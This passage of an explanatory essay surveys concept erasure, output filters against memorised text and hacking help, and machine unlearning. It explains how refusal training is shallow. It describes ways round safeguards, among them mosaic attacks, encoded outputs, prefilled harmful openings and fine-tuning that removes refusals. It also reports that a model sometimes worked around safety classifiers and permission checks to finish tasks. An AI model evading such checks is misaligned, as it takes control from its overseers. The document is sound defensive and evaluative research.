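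More recent methods reportedly achieve better trade-offs. Obliviator (Akbari et al., 2025) maps activations to a set of nonlinear features and repeatedly deletes the directions there that best predict the concept. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) trains a nonlinear probe and shifts each activation vector in the direction that most weakens the probe's prediction. It restricts these shifts to directions in which the activations of similar inputs naturally vary, and it retrains the probe every eight rounds to detect what remains of the concept. The strongest version, MANCE++, first uses LEACE to make the classes' means equal and then removes the largest differences in how the classes vary.

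One comparison tested LEACE, Obliviator and MANCE++ on 13 language models and three concepts: gender, the safety of an answer, and *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Each concept had a control concept that erasure should preserve, such as profession for gender. When the control could lose at most 3 percentage points of accuracy, a newly trained neural probe still beat guessing by an average of 18.6 points after LEACE, 4.0 after Obliviator and 0.0 after MANCE++. MANCE++ stayed within the limit in 37 of the 39 combinations of model and concept and reduced the probe to chance in 32, while Obliviator did so in 13. The difference was largest for gender, where MANCE++ reduced the probe to chance in 12 of the 13 models at a limit of 5 points and Obliviator in none.

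These results come from the MANCE paper, and some details favour MANCE. Each iterative method's score comes from the step that did best on the test data, which helps methods with many steps but not LEACE, which has only one. The tables also disagree on whether Obliviator stayed within the 3-point limit in 13 combinations or in all 39, so the count of 13 at chance is more reliable than the average of 4.0. Still, a fairly convincing comparison suggests that the restriction on shifts matters. A version of MANCE that could shift activations in any direction left 6 to 10 points above chance and broke the limit more often.

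MANCE++ also takes about eight minutes on a powerful graphics processor, compared with a few seconds for LEACE. It has no guarantee like the one for linear classifiers, and Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of probe with a single training recipe. A larger probe trained on more data might recover more of the erased concept, as a fresh classifier did in Elazar and Goldberg's tweet experiments when it got more data.

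Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data was generated, nobody can block every nonlinear classifier without wrecking the activations. In the worst case, an attribute could be present in encrypted form, and an editor unable to find it could not confirm that it had been deleted.

### Does the probe find the concept or compute it?

One objection to strong nonlinear probes is that they may learn to infer a concept from information that was right to keep. In the four-point example, a network might store x₁ for one task and x₂ for another and never multiply them. A probe that reads the class from these activations does the multiplication itself. Similarly, a biography's activations may record a profession, a school and a hobby, from which a good classifier can guess gender even if the network never represented it.

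John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed testing for this in 2019 by training the same probe on a *control task*, in which each word has a randomly chosen label. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its success on the real ones reflects its own ability to learn the task more than what the network represents. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers should use the strongest probe available to measure how much information the activations hold. But processing cannot add information, so a sentence's activations can never hold more information about its grammar than the sentence itself, and the success of a strong enough probe mostly confirms that the text contains the answer.

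The objection is right that a successful probe does not prove that the network held or used the concept. But that is a much weaker defence of a claim to have removed the concept, because the network's later layers are also nonlinear and could do the same computation as the probe, as could anyone with a copy of the activations. Hiring software that can work out applicants' gender from the activations can discriminate by gender even if the network had not already worked it out. Running the same probe on a control network never trained on the concept would show how much of the result comes from the probe itself, but an attribute like gender has no obvious control.

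Ablation is a better test of whether a network *uses* a concept. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used LEACE to erase 45 fine-grained parts of speech from BERT, and its accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 71.0%. Erasing the same number of random directions left it at 94.0%. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. Both models evidently rely on information about parts of speech that a linear classifier can read.

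A concept can be easiest to read from one layer of a network but used most in another. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time and found the largest effect at layer 11, although earlier work had found that linear probes read this information best from earlier layers.

*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, October 2026) also distinguishes what a probe can read from what a model writes. It studies a soft filter that shrinks certain directions in the activations of three language models without deleting them. A probe can undo the shrinking by using larger weights. A freshly trained linear probe read seven traits, including sycophancy and humour, as well from the filtered activations as from the originals, with a *balanced accuracy* (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 0.893 in both cases. LEACE reduced balanced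 accuracy to 0.663 and INLP to 0.669, while deleting random directions barely changed it.

A score of 0.663 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, probably because the proof guarantees equal class means only on the data used to fit the edit. Razdan and Balamurugan fitted the edit on 120 examples, which give only a rough estimate of the true means, and tested it on others.

Razdan and Balamurugan then compared the models' responses with and without the filter, keeping the rest of the intervention the same. The responses differed in 285 of 480 pairs, but the filter had no consistent effect on how strongly they showed the trait. So an edit that doesn't lower the accuracy of a newly trained linear probe can still change what a model writes. The experiment doesn't test whether a large drop in probe accuracy can leave the writing unchanged, because the researchers generated no responses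 after LEACE or INLP.

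## Filters that block memorised text and dangerous answers

The methods described so far edit a word's vector or a network's activations. A developer can instead leave the network unchanged and put a *filter* between it and its users. A filter is a separate program that checks what users send or what the model writes, and blocks anything that breaks a rule. Developers use filters to block text that a language model has memorised from its training data, and answers that could help someone do harm. A filter removes nothing from the network, so its success depends on how well it hides what the network has learned.

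### Never ten tokens in a row

Language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training text word for word, including people's contact details and code. In 2022 GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, had an optional filter that hid any suggestion matching about 150 characters of public code. GitHub did not publish the details, so Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a stricter filter, MemFree, and tested it on models with public training data (*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, 2022).

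A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. At each step, MemFree checks whether a candidate token would complete a run of ten tokens on its list of runs from the training data. If so, MemFree sets that token's probability to zero and the model has to pick another. The output therefore cannot contain any run on the list.

Searching 800 gigabytes of training text at every step would take too long. Ippolito and colleagues stored the runs in a *Bloom filter*, a compact table that never misses a stored run but sometimes gives a false match (about 1% of the time here). They left out runs that occur fewer than ten times, because models mostly memorise text that is repeated in their training data. The table took up 1.6 gigabytes.

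MemFree was tested by giving GPT-Neo, an open model, the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and comparing the next 50 tokens it wrote with the original. The largest version, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 passages exactly without MemFree and four with it. Those four were too rare in the training data to be in the table.

### What still came through

Ippolito and colleagues also measured near-copies. They counted the character changes needed to turn the output into the original, and they calculated BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that translation researchers use to compare two texts. They classed a passage as approximately memorised if its BLEU score was above 0.75.

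A text can pass MemFree and still exceed this threshold. Suppose a model has memorised a 50-word passage, and the filter forces it to change words 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41. No run of ten copied words remains, but the output still matches the passage in 45 of its 50 words, 40 of its 49 pairs of neighbouring words, 35 of its 48 triples and 30 of its 47 runs of four. BLEU multiplies these four shares and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.76.

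Real outputs followed this pattern. MemFree usually changed fewer than five of the 50 tokens, and the models often made up for the change with a misspelling, different spacing or "&" instead of "and". With MemFree on, BLEU averaged about 0.6 at every model size. Ippolito and colleagues count this as a clear reduction, because larger models scored much higher without the filter. It is hard to say how much leakage the 0.6 represents, because the average includes passages the model had never memorised and there was no never-trained control to show how well a model could guess the rest.

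In the worst case, twice as many passages of unfiltered output passed the 0.75 threshold for near-copies as matched exactly, so a filter for exact copies would have missed half of the passages above the threshold.

The researchers found the same weakness in products whose training data they could not see. With its filter on, Copilot would not complete a famous function from the video game Quake. When the researchers wrote the surrounding code in a different style, Copilot produced the same function in that style. Even without a change of style, Copilot sometimes reproduced widely copied text with a changed capital letter or a small error, and the result passed the filter. The researchers also gave a version of GPT-3 the openings of 42 open-source licences. It closely continued 30 of them when the text was in its normal format and 13 when it was in capitals. An exact filter would presumably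 not match the capitalised text.

### The definition of memorisation was too narrow

MemFree worked as designed, but its definition of memorisation was too narrow. It counted text as memorised only if it matched the training data exactly, while people who worry about privacy or copyright care whether someone would recognise the passage. A better filter with the same definition could at most eliminate the four remaining copies, and near-copies would still get through. Hard debiasing had a similar flaw, because gender was also encoded outside the direction it deleted.

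Ippolito and colleagues warn that their broader definition, which uses a BLEU threshold, may flag text that a human reader would not call copied, and that the line between memorising a passage and knowing a common fact is unclear. Even the ten-token rule blocks some harmless text. In a standard set of summaries of American bills, 89% of the reference summaries contained at least one blocked run of tokens, often part of the official name of an Act.

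Researchers have since largely accepted near-copies as memorisation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, lists approximate memorisation as a separate category and credits Ippolito and colleagues with it. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) accepts near-copies as evidence if they are long and close enough, because even an obvious copy rarely matches exactly over thousands of tokens. In a qualitative analysis, *Retracing the Past* (2025) found that near-copies kept almost all of the original's meaning, with similarity scores between 96.4% and 99.7%. Still, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), most earlier studies of extraction counted only exact matches.

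Tests can also overcount memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) notes that a model told to repeat a passage will do so whether or not it trained on it, so a high rate of copying does not by itself prove memorisation. Under its method, researchers measure how likely the model is to produce similar passages that were not in its training data, and count a passage as memorised only if the model is clearly more likely to produce that passage than the similar ones. Ippolito and colleagues made no such comparison, and many of the near-copies that got past MemFree were lists of numbers, some of which a model might continue correctly without having memorised them.

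### Why no filter can judge every meaning

Dangerous answers are harder to filter than memorised text, because the filter has to assess what a text means or what it would do. Many developers use a second language model for this. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no such filter can be fully reliable, however good the second model is.

The paper's first argument, about code, uses Rice's theorem. This 1953 result shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as stealing passwords. The paper acknowledges that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but the long struggle to detect computer viruses suggests that the problem is hard in practice.

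The second argument applies to texts of limited length. A user can ask the model to answer in a reversible code. A harmful answer in code is as harmful as the original to anyone who can decode it, so a consistent filter has to block both. For any permitted text x and any forbidden text y, some reversible code turns y into x. If the user might be using that code, x might be an encoded copy of y, so the filter has to block x too. A filter that checks only outputs must therefore either block everything or allow everything.

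This proof relies on the strong assumptions that the model can apply any code the user chooses and that the filter doesn't know which one it is. A developer who also checks the user's messages can look for the instruction to use a code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover filters that combine inputs and outputs, or filters that read the model's activations. The proof also requires the filter to be right every time, which no security measure achieves. A filter that blocked anything that looked encoded would block some harmless text and miss some harmful text, but it could still stop most misuse.

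Their third argument, which seems to me the most important in practice, is that harmless parts can make a harmful whole. Someone can ask for several ordinary pieces of software in separate conversations and then combine them. Each answer is acceptable, so a filter that checks one answer at a time has nothing to block. Glukhov and colleagues call this a *mosaic* attack. Its main limit is that the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, and for a difficult attack, working that out may take most of the effort.

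They conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and control who can access what, instead of relying on ever better classifiers.

### One set of weights, two products

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the two models have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company had done the same with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

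Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and whether to block them depends on both its output and the probe's. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. The probe, like those used in recovery tests, depends on information that is still in the model.

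The two products show how little a test of outputs can reveal about the weights. The classifiers fired throughout Anthropic's hacking tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concluded that it gives attackers no advantage over the older model. With the safeguards off, the same weights wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts against the JavaScript engine of an outdated version of the Firefox browser. (An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to take control of it.)

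Anthropic says getting round the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". Trajectory Labs, which it hired, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get exploits for known flaws, and never obtained a complete one from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions its testers split a task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, as in a mosaic attack. Only four of these sessions produced a working exploit, and in those a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models to manage about as much on their own, though it doesn't report a test of this.

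OpenAI also relies on suppression. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, meaning it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The public version does defensive work such as checking code for security but blocks the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI first gave the most advanced functions to a small group of testers, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

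Part of this protection is in the weights, because OpenAI also trains its models to decline such requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its refusals, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests without the classifiers that check real traffic, so users who try to get round the refusals in the product should succeed less often.

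### The case for relying on suppression

A company that keeps its weights private has a good argument for suppressing a dangerous skill rather than removing it, and for saying so openly. Unless the company also sells fine-tuning, its customers can try to recover the skill only by prompting, and a filter applies to every prompt.

The company can also correct a filter within days, without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's latest biology safeguards, which it also applied to the older Fable 5, fire 85% less often on elementary biology and medical questions than the first version did. The company can also let some users past the filter. Attackers and defenders both start by finding flaws in software, so removing that skill from the model would take it away from defenders too. Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 in a product that scans customers' code and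 suggests repairs.

I find this convincing for a hosted model if certain conditions hold. One is that the filter recognises misuse spread over many requests (a mosaic attack), which is presumably harder without records. CMOtech UK reported that when Fable 5 came out, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on such models for 30 days, partly to detect this kind of misuse. In September it began letting eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention until it finishes a system that stores the records on the customers' own cloud servers.

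The filter also has to cover the company's own staff and the model itself, since a model that runs software on its own can cause harm without a malicious user. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, the model had worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of Astra in which the model operates tools, and staff can stop a task.

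Above all, the weights have to stay private. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5.1 would have Mythos 5.1 without any of the external safeguards. OpenAI encrypts its saved copies of Astra and restricts access to them, partly for this reason. A rival can also copy a model by training another one on a large number of its answers, and Anthropic warns that such a copy could lack adequate safeguards.

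## Deleting a person's data from a trained model

An output filter leaves everything the model has learned in its weights, so it may not be enough for personal data. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), often called the right to be forgotten, gives people a right to have an organisation delete data about them, for example after they withdraw consent to its use. The article does not mention trained models, but it prompted researchers to ask what deleting data from a model would mean.

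The usual standard for deletion is that the model should be indistinguishable from one trained without the person's data, which is the never-trained control. Training starts from random weights and uses the data in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. The comparison is therefore between two probability distributions, one over the models that unlearning might produce and one over the models that retraining without the person's data might produce.

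### Retraining one part of the model

*Exact unlearning* makes these distributions identical. The obvious way is to delete the data and train again from scratch, but this is often too expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed a cheaper method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training.

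1. *Shard and isolate.* Split the training data into separate parts, called shards, and train one model on each, with no exchange of information between the models.
2. *Slice.* Feed each model its shard in slices, and save its weights before adding each new slice.
3. *Aggregate.* Put every question to all the models and combine their answers, for example by a vote.

Suppose a hospital splits its training data into ten shards of ten slices, and a patient's scan is in slice 8 of shard 3. If the patient asks for deletion, the hospital goes back to the weights that model 3 had before slice 8 and continues training without the scan. The other nine models were not trained on it. This procedure guarantees removal, but only of that one scan.

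This approach saves less retraining as deletion requests accumulate, as *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also points out. Ten random requests would affect between six and seven of the hospital's ten shards on average, and thirty would affect nearly all of them. Each model also learns from only a tenth of the data, and every answer requires running all ten models. Hayes and colleagues expect these drawbacks to make the approach extremely challenging for large modern models. Researchers still develop it for smaller ones. For example, *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses SISA to delete whole classes from image classifiers.

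### Approximate unlearning and its two tolerances

*Approximate unlearning* edits the existing weights and accepts a small difference from retraining. Its standard definition borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the result of a computation hardly depends on any one person's data. Let A be the training algorithm, D the full dataset, D_f the forget set, D_r the retain set and U the unlearning method. For every set S of possible models, the definition requires

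P[U(A(D), D_f) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D_r) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two probabilities swapped. The first tolerance, ε, limits how much more likely any outcome may become in proportion, and the second, δ, allows a small extra probability on top. If both are zero, unlearning is exact.

For example, let S be all the models that complete a certain patient's address correctly. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.001, and 1% of retrained models would complete the address correctly by luck. Then at most about 1.2% of unlearned models may do so.

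Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, used a related definition. Their example is a digit classifier that has to forget the number 9. Its owner can delete "9" from the list of possible answers, but the weights may still contain information about nines. Their definition therefore requires the weights to have nearly the same distribution as those of a network trained without the forgotten data. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. Processing the weights cannot increase this divergence, so if it is small for the weights, it is also small for the results of any test run on them.

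A method can satisfy this definition by ruining the network, for example by burying the weights in random noise. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimised the error on the retained data plus λ times the KL divergence. If a weight still differs from its retrained value by d after the edit, and the method adds noise with standard deviation σ, the divergence is at most d²/(2σ²). With d = 1, raising σ from 1 to 2 lowers this bound from 0.5 to 0.125 but does more damage to the network. Moving the weight closer to its retrained value also lowers the bound, without that damage. Golatkar and colleagues derived a formula that reaches the retrained value exactly, but only if the training loss is a quadratic function of the weights, which it is not for real networks.

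Most methods for deep networks have no proven tolerances at all, as Hayes and colleagues note, so their developers have to rely on experiments.

### How quickly the data come back

Golatkar and colleagues measured *relearning time*, the number of passes over the forgotten data that the treated network needed before its error on them fell to a fixed level. If a network retrained from scratch without those data needs ten passes and the treated one needs two, the treated network's weights must have given it a head start. AI safety researchers later used the same test for dangerous knowledge.

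Relearning the deleted data quickly is evidence that a network retained it only if a network retrained without that data learns it more slowly. Relearning time is also measured over the whole forget set, so it can look normal even if the network has kept a lot about one person and little about everyone else.

### Was this example in the training data?

*Membership inference* can test each example separately. An attacker with access to a model tries to work out whether it was trained on a given example. This is often possible because models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data. Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced such attacks on machine-learning classifiers in 2017. To test unlearning, the attacker instead tries to tell examples the model has unlearned from examples it was never trained on. If unlearning was perfect, even the best attacker can only guess and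 will be right half the time.

Most studies of unlearning tested it with one decision rule for every example, such as "above this confidence, the model once trained on it". Hayes and colleagues argue that this misses a lot, because some examples are much easier than others. Suppose networks' confidence in photos they never saw is spread evenly from 0% to 98%, and unlearning leaves the confidence for each photo 2 points higher than if the network had never seen it. The best single cutoff then tells unlearned photos from never-seen ones only about 51% of the time. An attacker who knows the usual never-seen confidence for each photo could be right nearly every time, if chance variation between training runs is small.

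To test whether an attacker could tell a model that had unlearned an image from one that had never seen it, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They then made each classifier unlearn 40 different selections of 200 images from one class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models for each method they tested. The attacker could practise on half of these, called *shadow models*. For each image in the class, the attacker took 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never seen it, and fitted a bell curve to each group's confidence scores. The attacker then judged that a model from the other half had unlearned the image if its score fitted the first curve better.

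Before any unlearning, this new attack and the best of the older ones both exceeded 78% accuracy. The two most successful unlearning methods were SCRUB, which pushes a network's predictions on the forget set away from the original's while keeping its other predictions close, and SPARSITY, which trains further on the retained data while pushing many weights towards zero. Against these two, the older attack's accuracy fell below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The new attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so the older attack overstated how well the methods worked. Even so, the new attack's accuracy was at most 65%, well below its level before unlearning. The older attack ranked the methods in much the same order, so it remains useful for comparing them when compute is limited.

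Unlearning made privacy worse for some people, which the averages don't show. Every method made some of the forgotten images easier to detect. SCRUB and SPARSITY also each made more than half of the retained images, which nobody had asked to delete, easier to detect, and another method did so for nearly 70%. Many of these methods train further on the retained data, which probably makes the network memorise those data more closely.

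The results for language models were worse. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 planted ones: 100 random strings, 100 invented private facts (such as a Jane Doe's salary) and 100 false answers. The model memorised all 300. They then tried to make it unlearn one group at a time. The new attack's accuracy never fell below 80% for the private facts or the false answers. With one of the two methods, the random strings became hard to detect after two passes, but by the tenth pass they were as easy to detect as before unlearning, because the model now assigned them a far lower probability than a model that had never seen them would.

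Hayes and colleagues tried to prevent this by no longer unlearning a string once the model assigned it a probability as low as models never trained on it did. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time, because unlearning the remaining strings kept lowering the probability of those they had already stopped unlearning.

Such a detection does not prove that the model still contains the content. If a model assigns an abnormally low probability to Jane Doe's salary, that may not help anyone learn the salary, but it reveals that her data were in the training set and that somebody asked to delete them. This kind of unlearning can therefore fail to protect privacy even when it has removed the content rather than suppressed it.

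The attacker also needs to know the training procedure, have similar data and train many models, which few real attackers could do. Hayes and colleagues accept this but argue that privacy is generally about the worst case. They also don't claim that their attack is the best possible, so a low score would not prove that unlearning had worked.

### Bringing back "forgotten" classes

Membership inference uses only a model's outputs, while the restoration test of Jang and colleagues also uses its activations. The test inserts the original network's features for a class into the treated network. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a general image classifier on two ten-class datasets and applied 12 methods to make it forget one class in each, birds in CIFAR-10 and petrol pumps in ImageNette. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class. The restored accuracy is the best result from the three layers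 they tried.

| Method | What it does | Birds: after unlearning, after restoration | Petrol pumps: after unlearning, after restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | Repeats the further training without the class | 0.0%, 99.6% | 0.0%, 99.0% |
| Finetune | Trains further on the other classes | 46.9%, 94.0% | 0.0%, 84.7% |
| AdvNegGrad | Raises the error on the class while training on the others | 0.0%, 100.0% | 0.0%, 82.0% |
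| RandomLabel | Trains on the class with random labels | 0.0%, 100.0% | 0.0%, 99.8% |
| SCRUB | Pushes predictions for the class away from the original's | 6.0%, 100.0% | 0.0%, 95.9% |
| SalUn | Changes only the weights most important for the class | 0.0%, 96.3% | 0.0%, 100.0% |
| L1-Sparse | Trains on the other classes while pushing weights towards zero | 0.0%, 99.4% | 0.0%, 96.9% |
| UNSIR | Damages the class with artificial noise, then repairs the rest | 0.0%, 86.7% | 0.0%, 82.3% |
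| SSD | Shrinks the weights most important for the class | 1.3%, 48.3% | 0.0%, 38.6% |
| CF-K | Trains only the last layers further, on the other classes | 12.2%, 27.2% | 0.7%, 0.2% |
| Bad-T | Imitates an incompetent network on the class | 9.5%, 0.6% | 0.2%, 7.4% |
| EU-K | Resets the last layers and retrains them on the other classes | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |

Restoration raised accuracy above 80% on both datasets for eight of the 12 methods. It often worked only at layers close to the output. For SCRUB on petrol pumps, accuracy stayed below 1% when Jang and colleagues restored layer 8 or 9 but reached 95.9% when they restored layer 10.

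Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods suppress a class and that EU-K, with 0% everywhere, effectively deletes it. The imported features weaken the case for suppression, and the 0% results do not show deletion. EU-K leaves the early layers of the original network unchanged, so they respond to a picture of a bird just as before. The new last layers have never learned to turn those responses into the label "bird", which alone could explain the 0% results.

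SCRUB and the sparsity method gave the best protection in Hayes and colleagues' experiments, but restoration brought accuracy back to at least 95% after both. CF-K did almost nothing against membership inference with Hayes and colleagues' settings, but it was among the four methods that best resisted restoration. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the networks and forget sets differed. Hayes and colleagues tested whether a network had lost particular photos, while Jang and colleagues tested whether it had lost the ability to recognise a kind of object. A request to delete a photo under Article 17 concerns the first.

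### Why the final weights cannot prove deletion

An organisation may also have to prove to others that it has deleted the data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the final weights cannot prove this, because training can produce the same weights with or without the person's data.

Networks learn from small batches of examples, and each batch changes the weights by the average of the changes its examples would produce individually. Suppose that a network has a single weight, that Alice's record would change it by 5, and that the two other records in her batch would change it by 1 and 3. The average is 3. Another batch, without Alice's record, might produce changes of 2, 3 and 4, which also average 3. If the organisation can find such a substitute for every batch that contained her record, it can present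 a training history without Alice that ends in exactly the same weights. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging* and report that it is feasible for standard networks and datasets.

In a real network the substitute matches only approximately, but an auditor who repeats a training step has to allow for small differences anyway, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware.

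Forging undermines two kinds of evidence of deletion. Some researchers count unlearning as successful if the new weights are close to weights that training without the data could produce, but an organisation that changes nothing would pass this test. The other kind is a log of the training run, with the saved weights and the data used at each step. The organisation can forge this by taking the original log and rewriting only the steps that involved Alice's data. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an organisation can only claim to have run a particular unlearning procedure, and that outsiders must be able to check that it did. They suggest verifiable computation, which produces a proof that a program ran as stated.

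They also argue, less convincingly, that nobody can define unlearning by the weights. The forged history leaves out Alice's record, but the organisation needed that record to choose the substitutes, so her data still shaped the result. Golatkar and colleagues ruled out this trick by requiring in their definition that the comparison network not depend on the deleted data in any way. A definition based on ordinary retraining with random batches therefore still makes sense, but forging shows that an outsider can't tell from one set of weights whether a network meets it.

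Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, accept that even full retraining cannot demonstrate deletion to an outside observer. They read the GDPR as requiring companies to show that they have complied, and propose a measure of *auditability* that the company computes itself. It compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models assign to each answer, and checks whether the gap is larger for the deleted data than for the rest. They tested 11 unlearning methods on language models, using questions about invented authors. No method did well on all four of auditability, forgetting, keeping other knowledge and hiding which data it had unlearned.

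These aims conflict, because a large gap is good evidence for the company but can also reveal to an attacker whose data the company deleted. For example, when asked about an author's awards, one unlearned model replied that it was not sure it could answer. If a method leaves too small a gap, Tiwary and colleagues therefore train the unlearned model further until it assigns the deleted answers much lower probability. They then hide this model from users. The original model drafts each reply, and the system compares the two models on the draft. If the gap is too large, the system requests another draft without the offending words.

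In the largest test on the invented authors, the average auditability score rose from 0.944 to 0.997, where 1 means the gap perfectly separates deleted from retained data. The score for hiding which data had been deleted rose from 0.753 to 0.993. But on a set of news articles, the system's score for retained knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380, because the deleted and retained articles shared many names and phrases.

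These scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The company computes them from two models that only it can see, so the person who asked for deletion still has to trust the company. The scores also describe the second model, while the original, which was trained on the person's data, still writes the replies. The system is in effect an output filter, and Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone who obtained the weights of either model might use the gap to extract the data that the person wanted deleted.

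## Refusal training

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline certain requests, such as a request for help with a burglary. It is not meant to delete what the model knows about burglary, whereas methods for deleting a person's data aim at removal, even when they fall short of it.

### How a model learns to decline

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The result, called a *base model*, continues whatever text it receives and will often answer a harmful request. Further training turns the base model into a chat model.

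This further training usually has two parts. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example replies, including refusals. In *preference training*, it learns from pairs of replies to the same request, one better than the other. A widely used form, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises the loss

L = −E[log σ(β log P − β log N)].

P is the probability of the better reply divided by its probability under the original model, N is the same ratio for the worse reply, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z), and β is a constant. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the loss with β = 1 falls to 0.22. Like the "I don't know" training in the Boardwalk example, the loss depends only on the replies, so it does not favour removal over suppression.

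The usual test of refusal training is to send a model harmful requests and count the harmful answers, and chat models do very well on it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used 330 such requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, and the chat version gave none. For Google's Gemma-7B, the rates were 85.4% and 2.1%.

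Such scores can be mistaken for proof that a model is safe. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) note in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* that the national cybersecurity agencies of Germany and the United States recommend this kind of training against AI-powered attacks. They object that the advice treats safety as something a model either has or lacks, and assumes that the training reliably produces it.

### A change in the first few tokens

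To see how the chat models differed from their base models, Qi and colleagues paired each of the 330 requests with a harmful answer from a tampered version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position in the answer, they gave both models the request and the answer so far, and measured the KL divergence between the models' probabilities for the next token.

The divergence between the chat model and the base model was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

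Training can make a whole answer improbable by lowering the probability of its first token alone, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If training cuts the first token's probability from 0.7 to 0.001 and leaves the later tokens' probabilities unchanged, the full answer becomes 700 times less likely.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why refusal training mainly affects the start of a reply. People who write example replies don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reward-based training, the model is scored on its own replies, and once those all begin with a refusal, it is hardly ever penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

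Refusals usually begin with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The researchers therefore gave such openings to the base models, which had never had refusal training, and let them write the rest. With five different openings, the base Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, and the base Gemma's from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A model without refusal training thus looks almost safe when its answer starts with a refusal, probably because text that begins by declining seldom goes on to help.

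The reverse test began the chat models' replies with the opening of a harmful answer. Anyone running an open model can do this, and Anthropic's interface for Claude also allowed it in 2024. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time after five supplied tokens and 57.0% after 40.

These rates measure willingness to comply better than they measure knowledge, because a model that had never learned chemistry could also comply and write nonsense, and there was no such model for comparison. Still, the low divergence later in the answer is good evidence that the chat model kept most of the base model's knowledge.

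Further training quickly undid the refusals. Six training steps on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and again the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. Those examples could have taught the model something harmful, but training on harmless conversation summaries also raised the rate, to 23.4%. The same training raised Gemma's rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%, so how easily training undoes refusals varies between models.

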